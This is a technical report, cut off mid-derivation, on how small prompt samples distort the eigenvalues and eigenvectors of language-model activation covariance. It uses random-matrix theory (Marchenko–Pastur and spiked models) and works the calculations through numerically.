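# Estimating the covariance of language-model activations from small task samples

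## What is an activation covariance matrix, and why is it hard to estimate from a few prompts?

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token position, called the activation vector. The length of this list is the hidden dimension, d, which is typically in the thousands (4096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B).

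A covariance matrix is a table of how several quantities vary together. For activation vectors with d coordinates, it has d rows and d columns, and each entry measures how strongly two coordinates rise and fall together as the prompt changes. Researchers who want to know how a model does a task, such as naming a country's capital, often run a few dozen or a few hundred examples through the model, compute this matrix, and find the directions along which the activations vary most. They then interpret these as the directions the model uses for the task. That interpretation is unreliable when the matrix is estimated from only a few dozen vectors of 4096 numbers, because the estimate is poor.

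### From prompts to a matrix

Each activation vector belongs to one prompt, one layer and one token position, so somebody has to choose the layer and the position. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, average over all positions, so that each prompt yields one vector per layer. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) does the same for reasoning problems, where the relevant pattern stretches over the whole solution. For harmful requests it takes a single position instead, because the model's choice between complying and refusing falls largely at the first generated token. (It also strings the vectors of all layers together, which multiplies their length by the number of layers.)

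Researchers can choose the layer by experiment. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) copies the activation at the query token from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt, one layer at a time, and measures how much of the correct behaviour returns. It then estimates the task directions in Llama-3-8B at layer 30. The choice matters because if the model has not yet represented the task at some layer, the directions of largest variance there reflect something else.

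Now stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix X with n rows and d columns. The sample size n is the number of independent vectors, usually one per prompt. Average the rows to get the mean, and subtract the mean from every row. This step is centring, and it gives a matrix X̄. The sample covariance is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\,\bar X^{\top}\bar X .$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of coordinates. To estimate the matrix, Johnstone, in *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, divides by n, as this report does, while *An Overview on the Estimation of Large Covariance and Precision Matrices* (2015) divides by n − 1. At n = 64 the two estimates differ by under 2%, and the choice doesn't affect the matrix's principal directions.

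S is an estimate. The thing it estimates is the population covariance Σ, the matrix that unlimited prompts from the same task would give.

If we project the centred activations onto a vector v of length 1, the variance of the projections is vᵀSv. The v that makes this variance largest is the leading eigenvector of S, and the variance along it is the leading eigenvalue. The second eigenvector is the direction of largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Equivalently, an eigenvector satisfies Sv = λv, which means that multiplying it by S only scales it by its eigenvalue λ. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so each one divided by that total is the share of variance its direction explains. Finding these directions and their variances is called principal component analysis (PCA).

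### An example to check by hand

Suppose a model had only two coordinates, and four prompts gave the activation vectors (5, 7), (1, 3), (4, 4) and (2, 6). The mean is (3, 5). After centring, the vectors are (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The squares of the first coordinate sum to 10, as do those of the second, and the products of the two coordinates sum to 6. Dividing by 4,

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

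Multiplying S by (1, 1) gives (4, 4), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). So the eigenvectors are the two diagonals, with eigenvalues 4 and 1, and the first diagonal accounts for 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the variance.

Centring matters even here. Without it, the leading eigenvector lies within about one degree of the mean vector (3, 5), so it shows where the points are centred rather than how they vary.

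Suppose these four vectors are the entire population and a researcher sees only two of them. There are six possible pairs. The pair (5, 7) and (1, 3) gives exactly the right leading direction, but with an eigenvalue of 8 instead of 4. Four pairs give a direction about 27 degrees off. The last pair, (4, 4) and (2, 6), gives a direction perpendicular to the right one. In all six cases, the leading direction explains 100% of the sample variance, because two points always lie on a line. Small samples of activations have the same two problems, since the leading direction can be wrong and its share of the variance is overstated.

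### Why anyone computes these eigenvectors, and why n is small

Researchers hope to replace thousands of coordinates with a handful of directions that they can inspect, edit or delete. For example, in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) ran 200-prompt samples of word-pair tasks, such as country and capital, through six models. Thirty principal components accounted for 40 to 90% of the variance. Among those thirty, they looked for components along which a linear formula could predict the answer token from the question and separator tokens. They then altered the last separator token along either the three components where the formula worked best or the three where it worked worst. In three of the four models they tested this way, altering the token along the best three changed the model's answer in at least 96% of trials,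 compared with at most 25% for the worst three. The fourth model, gemma-3-27b-it, responded less, and on one task hardly at all.

*DecodeShare* (2026) also uses activation covariance, but to find directions that tasks share. It subtracts each task's mean, pools the activations of all tasks, and computes the leading eigenvectors of the pooled covariance. It counts a direction as shared for a task when that direction accounts for more than a set fraction of the task's variance.

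Large variance is only a rough guide to importance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes PCA as fast and stable but argues that much of the interesting information depends on context and need not show up as variance. Eigenvectors must also be at right angles to one another, while the features a model uses can overlap. On a recent benchmark, PCA did worse than most baselines at both steering models and detecting concepts. It sometimes beats sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that break activations into many rarely active features) at localisation, but it generally trails simple supervised methods. These problems would remain even with unlimited data, and having only a few prompts adds sampling error.

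Samples are small for two reasons. First, it takes work to write or select task prompts and check that they all pose the same problem. Second, each prompt often gives only one usable activation vector, at the position where the model forms its answer. By contrast, a study of models predicting every next token of a sequence, such as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), gets M × L usable vectors from M sequences of length L.

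A researcher can still collect every token, as Lee and Vijayan did. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (Subedi, Shen and Zhao, 2026) describes a trade-off between pooling all tokens, which gives more vectors and a steadier estimate of what the positions share, and using only the prediction position, which is tied more directly to the task. Its main classification experiments use the prediction position, though it reports that all-token pooling can do better. Tokens from one prompt share a context and are not independent draws, so 64 prompts of 50 tokens give 3,200 rows but an effective sample size below 3,200.

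### Counting the unknowns

The covariance matrix of d-dimensional activations is symmetric, so it contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers. For d = 4096, that is 8,390,656. A sample of n = 64 activation vectors contains 64 × 4096 = 262,144 numbers, so there are about 32 unknowns for every number observed. The ratio of dimension to sample size, called the aspect ratio, is γ = d/n = 64. These values of d and n are a useful and realistic running example, since Subedi and colleagues mention this combination for language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

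Covariance can be estimated well when there are many vectors per dimension. In *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, Feucht (2026) drew 800 points from a two-dimensional distribution with variances of 0.9 and 3.5 and a covariance of −0.8. The sample gave 0.95, 3.43 and −0.88, so each of the three estimates was within 0.1 of its true value. Having as many vectors per dimension at d = 4096 would take about 1.6 million prompts. That is conceivable for general text, and Feucht notes that ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, uses 100,000 sampled vectors for a matrix of this kind. It is not feasible for a curated task.

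The leading eigenvector alone has fewer free parameters, 4,095, but there are still only 64 vectors to estimate it from. The classical guarantee that the leading sample eigenvector converges to the true one doesn't apply here, because it assumes that d stays fixed while n grows. *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (Shen, Shen and Marron, 2012) also covers the cases where n and d grow together and where d grows while n stays fixed. In those cases, a larger sample or a larger leading eigenvalue makes the true eigenvector easier to recover, and a larger dimension makes it harder. If the dimension grows fast enough relative to the other two, the angle between the sample eigenvector and the true one tends to 90 degrees, as happened with the unlucky pair of points above.

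Statisticians often deal with a shortage of samples by assuming that Σ has some structure. *An Overview on the Estimation of Large Covariance and Precision Matrices* discusses methods that assume most off-diagonal entries of Σ are nearly zero, which greatly reduces the number of unknowns. There is little obvious reason to expect this of activations, since a model can spread one feature over many coordinates.

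### At most n − 1 eigenvalues

Having only n prompts also limits S to at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. S is a sum of n matrices, one per prompt, each involving only the direction of that prompt's centred vector, so it can have at most n nonzero eigenvalues. Centring lowers the limit to n − 1 because the centred vectors add up to zero, so any n − 1 of them determine the last.

In the running example, at most 63 of the 4,096 sample eigenvalues are nonzero, whatever the model's activations are. If the population varies in all 4,096 directions, S still assigns all the sample variance to at most 63 of them, so it overstates the variance in those directions. S also has no inverse, which rules out any method that needs one, including the usual way of rescaling activations to equal variance in every direction. Xenos and colleagues, whose steering method depends on such matrices, list very small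 samples among its limitations because the estimates can become ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the data produce large changes in the result.

### The inner-product shortcut

The same limit makes the computation cheap. In place of S, form the n × n matrix of inner products between centred vectors,

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\,\bar X\bar X^{\top}.$$

G has the same nonzero eigenvalues as S. *PhysGuard* (2026), a paper about neural networks that simulate physical systems, gives a short proof. If Gv = λv with λ and v nonzero, multiplying both sides on the left by X̄ᵀ gives S(X̄ᵀv) = λ(X̄ᵀv). The vector X̄ᵀv cannot be zero, because then Gv would be zero too, so it is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ. If v has length 1, dividing X̄ᵀv by √(nλ) gives it length 1 as well. The same argument in reverse shows that every nonzero eigenvalue of S is also an eigenvalue of G.

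In the two-coordinate example, G is a 4 × 4 matrix with eigenvalues 4, 1, 0 and 0. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 4 has weight 1 on the first prompt and −1 on the second. Combining their centred vectors with those weights gives (4, 4), which again lies along the first diagonal.

For d = 4096 and n = 64, G has 4,096 entries and S has 16.8 million. The time to decompose a matrix grows with the cube of its side, so decomposing G instead of S is about 262,000 times faster. *Layer by Layer* (2025), a study of the hidden layers of language models, uses the same equality to compute an entropy from the eigenvalues.

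The trick saves even more time when the analysis is repeated. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026), which applies it to successive changes in a network's weights during training, computes all pairwise inner products once and then extracts a small block for each time window. The same method works for prompts. To check whether an eigenvalue persists when ten prompts are removed, we can take the remaining 54 × 54 block of inner products, centre it again by subtracting row and column means and adding back the overall mean, and decompose it. A thousand repetitions take seconds, so when n is small there is little reason to skip tests that need many re-runs on altered samples.

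### Sample sizes in recent studies

*The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the characters that language models can play, applied PCA to 377 to 463 vectors per model, each representing one role. Four to 19 components explained 70% of the variance among roles. The components of this "persona space" explained only 19.4 to 33.6% of the variance in 18,777 ordinary chat responses. The share of variance that a set of directions explains therefore depends on which activations are measured, and it can fall by half or more when they change.

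A small sample can leave unclear how many directions matter for a task, as a measurement by Subedi and colleagues shows. They study LoRA, a method that adapts a model to a task by training two small matrices in place of the full weights, and they initialise one of those matrices with the leading eigenvectors of activations. To check that activations concentrate in a few directions, they took 64 labelled examples, roughly balanced between classes, from each of two datasets: AG News, which sorts news stories by topic, and SST-2, which sorts film-review sentences by sentiment. They ran these through BERT-base, an older and smaller language model with d = 768, and kept the final-layer vector at [CLS], a special position at the start of the input that classifiers read. For each dataset, they centred the 64 vectors and computed the eigenvalues of S. The eight largest accounted for 38% of the variance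 for AG News and 46% for SST-2. The eigenvalues decreased smoothly, with no gap to show where the task's directions might end.

S has at most 63 nonzero eigenvalues here, as Subedi and colleagues point out, so the eight largest must hold at least 8/63 of the total, or 12.7%, even if all 63 are equal. This makes the 38% less impressive than it seems when the eight directions are counted as about 1% of 768. Sampling noise makes the eigenvalues unequal, which raises the expected share above 12.7%, and anyone quoting the 38% or the 46% needs to know by how much.

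## What eigenvalues does sampling noise alone produce?

The baseline for any such comparison is a population with no preferred direction, in which every coordinate of the activation vector varies independently with the same variance σ². Its covariance Σ is σ² times the identity matrix, so all the eigenvalues of Σ equal σ². In the running example, σ² = 1, d = 4096 and n = 64. The largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance S is then about 80, even though every eigenvalue of Σ is 1.

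These eigenvalues are surprising because each entry of S is close to its true value. The diagonal entries should be 1 and are typically off by about 0.18, while the others should be 0 and are typically off by about 0.13. *Signal Processing in Large Systems* (2011) describes the same mismatch between entries and eigenvalues in the limit of large matrices. When d is twice n, every entry of S approaches the matching entry of the identity matrix, yet half of the eigenvalues of S are exactly zero. The errors are small, but there are millions of them, and the eigenvalues depend on all of them together.

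### Why the eigenvalues cluster around γ

The n × n matrix of inner products, G, helps explain the result because it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as S. Ignoring centring, the squared length of a noise vector is a sum of 4,096 squared coordinates that average 1, so it is 4096 give or take about 90, or 2%. The inner product of two different vectors is a sum of 4,096 products that are negative as often as positive, so it is 0 give or take 64. The vectors for two prompts are therefore typically within about a degree of perpendicular.

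*PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (Jung and Marron, 2009) studies the extreme case, where n stays fixed and d grows without limit. Every vector then has length close to √d, any two vectors are about √(2d) apart, and G approaches a multiple of the identity matrix.

G includes a factor of 1/n, with n = 64, so its diagonal entries are close to 64 and its off-diagonal entries are 0, give or take 1. If the vectors were exactly perpendicular and equally long, all the eigenvalues would equal γ = 64.

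The small off-diagonal entries then spread the eigenvalues around 64. Wigner's semicircle law gives the size of the spread, and *PCA in high dimensions, random matrix theory and financial applications* (Cucuringu, 2023) illustrates the law with simulations. A large symmetric n × n matrix of random entries with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has eigenvalues between about −2√n and 2√n. For n = 64, that range is −16 to 16, so the eigenvalues of G should run from about 48 to 80. The exact theory gives 49 to 81.

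The eigenvectors are less reliable than the eigenvalues. Every direction is an eigenvector of the identity matrix, so when G is close to a multiple of it, the leading directions depend only on chance. Jung and Marron write that the sample eigenvectors tend to be an arbitrary choice. A second batch of 64 noise prompts would give a leading direction nearly perpendicular to that of the first.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

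Marchenko and Pastur (1967), in *Distribution of eigenvalues for some sets of random matrices*, worked out the whole distribution. In its usual form, their law assumes that the entries of X are independent, with mean 0 and the same variance σ², and that d and n grow together while d/n approaches a fixed γ. The entries need not follow a normal distribution, though Marchenko and Pastur do require a finite fourth moment (the average fourth power of an entry). The histogram of the eigenvalues of S then approaches the density

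$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\sigma^2\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2(\sqrt{\gamma} \pm 1)^2,$$

between λ₋ and λ₊, and zero outside. This range is the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. When d exceeds n, the density accounts for only a fraction 1/γ of the eigenvalues, and the remaining 1 − 1/γ are exactly zero.

The 1967 paper builds the matrix by adding up contributions from single random vectors, as in the picture of nearly perpendicular prompts. In its first example, n random directions each contribute a matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue τ. The bulk of the sum's nonzero eigenvalues lies between τ(1 − √c)² and τ(1 + √c)², where c = n/d. In the running example, each prompt contributes an eigenvalue of about γσ² = 64, and c = 1/64, so the edges are 64 × (7/8)² = 49 and 64 × (9/8)² = 81.

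Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, and the law needs more than zero correlation. Jung and Marron give an example, due to John Kent, in which half the vectors, chosen at random, are longer than the rest by a fixed factor. The coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so Σ is still a multiple of the identity, but the lengths no longer agree and G does not approach a multiple of the identity. (Activations depart from the assumptions in several ways, which a later section takes up.)

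The law describes the eigenvalue histogram as a whole, so by itself it doesn't rule out a few eigenvalues outside the bulk. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) makes this point and adds that a separate result rules out such outliers in the limit. At finite n, the largest noise eigenvalue still varies somewhat from sample to sample.

Rice (2026) notes in *Spurious Information in Large Markets* that, for normally distributed data, the theory holds with n − 1 in place of n when the data are centred on an estimated mean. In the running example, using 63 in place of 64, with S still dividing by 64, gives edges of 49.1 and 80.9, so the correction hardly matters here.

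### Where the edges come from

Rice gives a short derivation that removes one observation at a time. For a number z, let R be the inverse of zI − S, and let g(z) be the average of 1/(z − λ) over the d eigenvalues λ of S. This average is also the average diagonal entry of R. The function g determines the histogram of eigenvalues, so it is enough to find an equation for g.

Write x_t for the activation vector of prompt t. Multiplying zI − S by R gives the identity matrix, and adding up the diagonal entries of both sides gives

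$$z\,d\,g - \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\,x_t^\top R\,x_t = d .$$

The awkward part is that R itself depends on x_t. So let R_t be the same inverse computed without prompt t, and let q_t = x_tᵀR_t x_t/n. A standard identity for matrices that differ by one such term, the Sherman–Morrison formula, turns each summand into q_t/(1 − q_t). Now x_t is independent of R_t, and q_t adds up contributions from thousands of coordinates, so it settles close to its mean. That mean is approximately γσ²g, because leaving out one prompt barely changes the average diagonal entry. All n summands are then nearly equal, and dividing by d leaves

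$$z g - \frac{\sigma^2 g}{1 - \gamma\sigma^2 g} = 1 .$$

With σ² = 1, this is the quadratic equation γz g² − (z − 1 + γ)g + 1 = 0. Its solutions are real outside the bulk and complex inside it, where the density is the absolute value of the imaginary part of g divided by π. The solutions switch from real to complex at the edges of the bulk, where (z − 1 + γ)² = 4γz. For γ = 64 this condition is (z + 63)² = 256z, so the edges are at z = 49 and z = 81.

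Marchenko and Pastur's proof also examines what changes when one random vector is added to the sum. *Mathematics of Data Science* sketches another proof, which uses combinatorics to compute the average of each power of the eigenvalues (λ, λ², λ³ and so on) and then recovers the distribution from those averages.

### What pure noise looks like on a plot

The true eigenvalues in this structureless model are all 1, but the sample covariance from 64 prompts would have 4,033 zero eigenvalues and 63 nonzero ones. The law predicts that the largest is about 80, the 16th about 70, the 32nd about 64, the 48th about 58 and the smallest nonzero one about 50.

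Plotted in order, these eigenvalues fall steadily and then drop to zero after the 63rd. The steady fall comes from sampling noise and isn't evidence that some directions matter more than others. The drop only reflects the number of prompts, though it could be mistaken for a sign that the activations occupy a 63-dimensional subspace. Cumulative shares are just as misleading. The first 29 components hold half of the sample variance and the first 56, or 1.4% of the dimensions, hold 90%, while it takes 3,687 directions to reach 90% in the population.

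The top component holds about 2% of the variance (81 of 4,032). Its true share is 1/4096, or 0.024%, so the sample overstates it by a factor of about 80. Still, equal-variance noise does not produce a leading component with 20% or 30% of the variance at this d and n. The sum over many components is more likely to mislead than the first one alone.

More prompts bring the eigenvalues down, but slowly:

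| Prompts (n) | Aspect ratio (γ) | Zero eigenvalues | Bulk (all true values are 1) | Share of the top component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 4,033 | 49 to 81 | 2.0% |
| 256 | 16 | 3,841 | 9 to 25 | 0.6% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 3,073 | 1 to 9 | 0.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 0.1% |

With 256 prompts, the largest eigenvalue is still 25 times its true value. The curve also gets steeper as the sample grows. The largest nonzero eigenvalue is 1.7 times the smallest at n = 64, 2.8 times at n = 256 and 9 times at n = 1,024, and this ratio starts to shrink only once n exceeds d. So a steeper decline after quadrupling the sample isn't evidence that structure is emerging.

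Even then, the spread shrinks slowly as the number of prompts grows. *Mathematics of Data Science* simulates pure noise with 1,000 vectors in 500 dimensions, where the bulk runs from 0.09 to 2.9, and warns that a reader could mistake the plot for evidence of low-dimensional structure. With ten prompts per dimension, or 40,960 prompts at d = 4096, the bulk still runs from 0.47 to 1.73.

### The 64 examples in 768 dimensions

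The same calculation gives the baseline missing from Subedi and colleagues' measurement on BERT-base, where the top eight components held 38% of the variance for AG News and 46% for SST-2. We can set the noise variance to 1 because it scales every eigenvalue equally and so doesn't change any component's share of the total.

With d = 768 and 63 effective observations, the bulk runs from 6.1 to 19.9. The 63 nonzero eigenvalues sum to 768 × 63/64 = 756, an average of 12 each. Even if the eight largest were at the upper edge, they would make up only 8 × 19.9/756 = 21% of the total.

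The law gives a more exact figure. It puts 8/63 of the nonzero eigenvalues above 16.5, so the top eight should lie between 16.5 and 19.9. To get their share, multiply the density by λ and integrate from 16.5 upwards. The λ in the denominator cancels, which leaves a half-ellipse, and the share of variance above a cut t is

$$\frac{\theta - \sin\theta\cos\theta}{\pi}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{t - m}{w},$$

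where m is the midpoint of the bulk and w is half its width. Here m = 13.0 and w = 6.9, so θ is 1.03 radians and the share is 19%. That corresponds to an average of 17.8 for the top eight eigenvalues.

If the eigenvalues were equal, the top eight would hold 12.7% of the variance, and sampling noise alone raises this to 19%. The measured 38% is twice the noise figure, and the measured 46% is about 2.4 times it. Both are well above the 21% ceiling. Subedi and colleagues are therefore right that these activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions than equal-variance noise would, but 64 vectors of such noise would produce about half of the figure reported for AG News.

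The comparison rules out only a population with equal variance in all 768 directions. A population whose variance declined gradually over hundreds of directions would also produce more than 19%, even without a small set of task directions, and the smooth decline that Subedi and colleagues observed is compatible with this. The difference between 38% and 19% is therefore not a measure of the task's share.

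### Estimating the noise variance

Locating the bulk requires σ², although computing shares of variance does not. Both edges of the bulk are proportional to σ², which nobody knows in advance for real activations. If σ² is 1 but a researcher uses 1.25, the calculated upper edge in the running example moves from 81 to 101, and any eigenvalue between those values that reflects real structure will look like noise.

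Dividing the total sample variance by d gives a good estimate of σ² for pure noise, but real structure inflates the estimate. If one strong direction replaced a typical noise eigenvalue of 64 with an eigenvalue of 1,000, the average nonzero eigenvalue would rise from 64 to 79, and the estimate of σ² would rise by 23%.

Discarding the leading components and averaging the remaining eigenvalues errs in the other direction, giving too low an estimate of σ². This average is the maximum-likelihood estimate in the standard statistical model of PCA. *On estimation of the noise variance in high-dimensional probabilistic principal component analysis* (2013) reports that it seriously underestimates σ² in high dimensions and derives a correction. The estimate is too low because the leading sample components contain a lot of noise, which is discarded with them. In the noise-only example, a researcher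 who treated the top eight components as signal would discard 15% of the variance but only 0.2% of the dimensions, and would estimate σ² at 0.84.

The median avoids both problems. Dividing the median of the nonzero sample eigenvalues by the median that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for σ² = 1 gives an estimate of σ². In the running example, the predicted median is 63.7. The one huge eigenvalue that raised the average by 23% would move the median up by about one place in the ranking, or 0.4. The law's median has no simple formula, but a computer can find it by integrating the density until the area reaches one half, as *Beyond Explained Variance* (2026) describes.

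*Multidimensional Scaling of Noisy High Dimensional Data* (2018) proves that such an estimate converges to the true σ² when all but a fixed number of the eigenvalues follow the law. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/√3* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) uses the same idea to set a cut-off for the singular values of a noisy square matrix. The cut-off is 2.309√n σ when σ is known, and 2.858 times the median singular value when it isn't. The singular values of X̄ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of S, up to a constant.

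When d is far above n, the median of all 4,096 eigenvalues is zero, so it can't be used to estimate σ². The median nonzero eigenvalue can be used, but only after dividing it by 64. Even then, the estimate is too high when strong real directions account for a sizeable share of the nonzero eigenvalues in a small sample. If they accounted for 20 of the 63, the estimate would be too high by roughly 8%.

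The alternative is to estimate σ² by fitting the curve to the bulk of the histogram. Cucuringu's lecture does this for daily returns of 431 stocks over 2,155 days, with each stock scaled to variance 1. The largest eigenvalue is 105, far outside any noise bulk. The best fit to the rest gives σ² = 0.53, so roughly half of the variance behaves like noise. This is only a rough estimate, because the ratio of days to stocks was also adjusted in the fit and came out at 2.9 instead of the true 5. If the bulk were equal-variance noise, the fit should have recovered the true ratio. When Cucuringu shuffled each stock's returns separately, which destroys the correlations between stocks, the eigenvalues did follow the law with the true ratio.

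Ettori (2026), in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, compresses BERT and other networks by fitting the Marchenko–Pastur density to the eigenvalues of a layer's activation covariance. The fit gives σ² and the upper edge, and the method keeps only the directions whose eigenvalues exceed that edge. A quantile of the sample eigenvalues sets the variance used in the fit. Ettori found that quantiles around the median gave the best trade-off between size and accuracy, while higher ones discarded too much. On BERT-base the method removed 81% of the parameters, and average accuracy on three language tasks rose by 1.8%. This is good evidence that the discarded directions were unnecessary for those tasks after retraining. The evidence about σ² is weaker because Ettori judged the quantile by the compressed network's performance, and a cut-off can give good performance without matching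 the true noise level.

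## When does a real direction stand out, and how accurately is it recovered?

Suppose the noise population now has one preferred direction. The activations still have variance 1 in 4,095 of the 4,096 directions, but along the remaining one, a vector v of length 1, they have a larger variance ℓ. The population covariance is then

$$\Sigma = I + (\ell - 1)\,v v^{\top},$$

with one eigenvalue equal to ℓ and all the others equal to 1. Johnstone (2001), in *On the distribution of the largest eigenvalue in principal components analysis*, introduced this as the "spiked" covariance model, and the eigenvalue ℓ is the spike. The model allows several spikes, as long as their number stays fixed while d and n grow.

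In one of Johnstone's examples, 162 recordings of a single speech sound, each described by 256 numbers, gave three sample eigenvalues well above the rest. This raised the question of whether a few real directions could also pull up noise eigenvalues. Johnstone showed that they don't, because with r spikes, the sample eigenvalue ranked r + 1 tends to be smaller than the largest eigenvalue of pure noise. So if the spiked model holds, two eigenvalues clearly beyond the bulk mean there are at least two real directions.

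In the running example, one direction has ℓ = 17 times the variance of any other, yet it only just stands out in a sample of 64 prompts.

### The three formulas

Let d and n grow together with γ = d/n fixed, and let the noise variance be 1. The spike produces a sample eigenvalue outside the Marchenko–Pastur bulk only if

$$\ell > 1 + \sqrt{\gamma}.$$

In that case the sample eigenvalue λ approaches

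$$\lambda = \ell\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{\ell - 1}\right),$$

and the angle φ between the leading sample eigenvector and v satisfies

$$\cos^2\varphi = \frac{1 - \gamma/(\ell-1)^2}{1 + \gamma/(\ell-1)}.$$

If ℓ is at or below the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue goes to the bulk edge, (1 + √γ)², and the cosine goes to zero. If the noise variance σ² is not 1, the formulas hold with ℓ/σ² in place of ℓ and λ/σ² in place of λ.

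In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved that the behaviour changes at the threshold for normally distributed complex-valued data with at least as many samples as dimensions. They conjectured the same threshold for real-valued data. In *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, Baik and Silverstein (2004) proved the threshold and the eigenvalue formula for real-valued data too, without assuming a normal distribution and for any γ, including values above 1. Paul (2007) derived the eigenvector formula for normally distributed data in *Asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for a large dimensional spiked covariance model*.

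The formulas describe the limit of large matrices, but they are fairly accurate at moderate sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 1,000 vectors in 2,000 dimensions with spikes of 3 and 4, for which the theory predicts sample eigenvalues of 6 and 6.67. Normally distributed data gave 5.85 and 6.40, and random ±1 data gave 6.01 and 6.73. They also included a direction with variance 0.1, well below the noise variance. In theory, such a direction produces no separate sample eigenvalue when d exceeds n, so this kind of analysis can't detect from a small sample that a task suppresses variation along some direction.

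### The running example

For γ = 64 the threshold is 1 + 8 = 9, so a spike of 17 is above it. The sample eigenvalue is 17 × (1 + 64/16) = 85, which is just past the bulk edge at 81 and five times the true variance. The squared cosine between the sample eigenvector and the true direction is (1 − 64/256)/(1 + 64/16) = 0.75/5 = 0.15, so the angle between them is about 67 degrees.

This spike would be easy to overlook on a plot of the eigenvalues, because the top component holds 2.1% of the sample variance, compared with 2.0% for pure noise. Johnstone's approximation gives the largest pure-noise eigenvalue a mean of 80.3 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Paul showed that the spike's eigenvalue is approximately normally distributed around its limit, here with a larger standard deviation of about 2.6. Most, but not all, samples of 64 prompts would therefore give a leading eigenvalue above the usual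 noise range.

The error in the direction is harder to notice and does more damage. A squared cosine of 0.15 means that 85% of the estimated direction's squared length lies in directions where the population has only noise. If a researcher estimates the direction from 64 prompts and then measures fresh activations along it, their variance is only 1 + 16 × 0.15 = 3.4, compared with a sample eigenvalue of 85 and a variance of 17 along the true direction.

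A second researcher using 64 different prompts from the same task would find a leading direction about 81 degrees from the first. Each estimate has a cosine of 0.39 with v and is otherwise random, so the cosine between the two is about 0.39², or 0.15. Both estimates still contain the real direction v, so the large angle between them doesn't show that either is pure noise.

Researchers often test whether a model uses a direction by deleting their estimate of it from the activations. Here the deletion would leave 85% of the spike's extra variance in place, so unchanged behaviour would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't use v.

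### Where the threshold and the inflation come from

Baik and colleagues wrote that the critical value came from the details of their computation and that they did not yet have an intuitive explanation for it. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009) gave one in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* by studying how a random matrix changes when a matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue is added to it. Their argument is easiest to follow on G, the n × n matrix of inner products.

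Split each activation vector into its part along v and the rest. The inner products of the remaining parts form a noise-only matrix G₀, whose eigenvalues μ₁, …, μₙ lie in the bulk, between 49 and 81. The parts along v have variance ℓ. Write them as √ℓ times a list of n scores with variance 1, one for each prompt, and divide that list by √n to get a vector u of length close to 1. Then

$$G = G_0 + \ell\,u u^{\top}.$$

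Suppose λ is an eigenvalue of G but not of G₀, with eigenvector w. Rearranging Gw = λw shows that w equals ℓ(uᵀw) times (λI − G₀)⁻¹u. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ and cancelling uᵀw leaves

$$u^{\top}(\lambda I - G_0)^{-1}u = \frac{1}{\ell}.$$

The left side is a weighted average of 1/(λ − μₖ) over the noise eigenvalues, where the weights are the squared components of u along the eigenvectors of G₀. The scores are independent of the noise in the other directions, so for large n the weights are all roughly 1/n. A value λ outside the bulk is then an eigenvalue when the unweighted average of 1/(λ − μₖ) equals 1/ℓ.

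As λ falls from a very large value towards the bulk edge at 81, this average, h(λ), rises from near zero because λ is getting closer to the noise eigenvalues. It reaches only 1/9 at the edge, because the noise eigenvalues thin out there and too few of them lie close to it. A spike of size ℓ has a solution above 81 only if 1/ℓ is below 1/9, so ℓ must be greater than 9.

The Marchenko–Pastur equation from the previous section gives the numbers. Rewritten for the average over the n eigenvalues of G₀, it becomes

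$$\lambda = \frac{1}{h} + \frac{\gamma}{1 - h}.$$

Substituting h = 1/ℓ gives the eigenvalue formula, λ = ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ − 1). As h increases from zero, λ falls to a minimum of (1 + √γ)² at h = 1/(1 + √γ), then rises. This minimum is the bulk edge, and the corresponding value ℓ = 1 + √γ is the threshold. Baik and Silverstein find the threshold from the slope of the same function.

The eigenvalue formula can also be written as ℓ + γ + γ/(ℓ − 1), which in the running example is 17 + 64 + 4. The 17 is the real variance. The 64 comes from the noise in the other 4,095 directions, which gives G₀ eigenvalues of around 64 to which the spike is added. The 4 comes from the leading eigenvector tilting away from u towards combinations of prompts whose noise happens to be larger than average.

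### Why the scores come out better than the direction

The same calculation gives the angle, in two steps. First, since w has length 1, the expression for w above implies that (uᵀw)² is 1 divided by ℓ² times the average of 1/(λ − μₖ)². This works out as

$$(u^{\top}w)^2 = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{(\ell-1)^2},$$

or 0.75 in the running example. It measures how well the leading eigenvector of G matches the real scores of the 64 prompts.

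The second step uses the inner-product shortcut to turn w into the sample eigenvector. The component of that eigenvector along v is √(ℓ/λ) uᵀw, so

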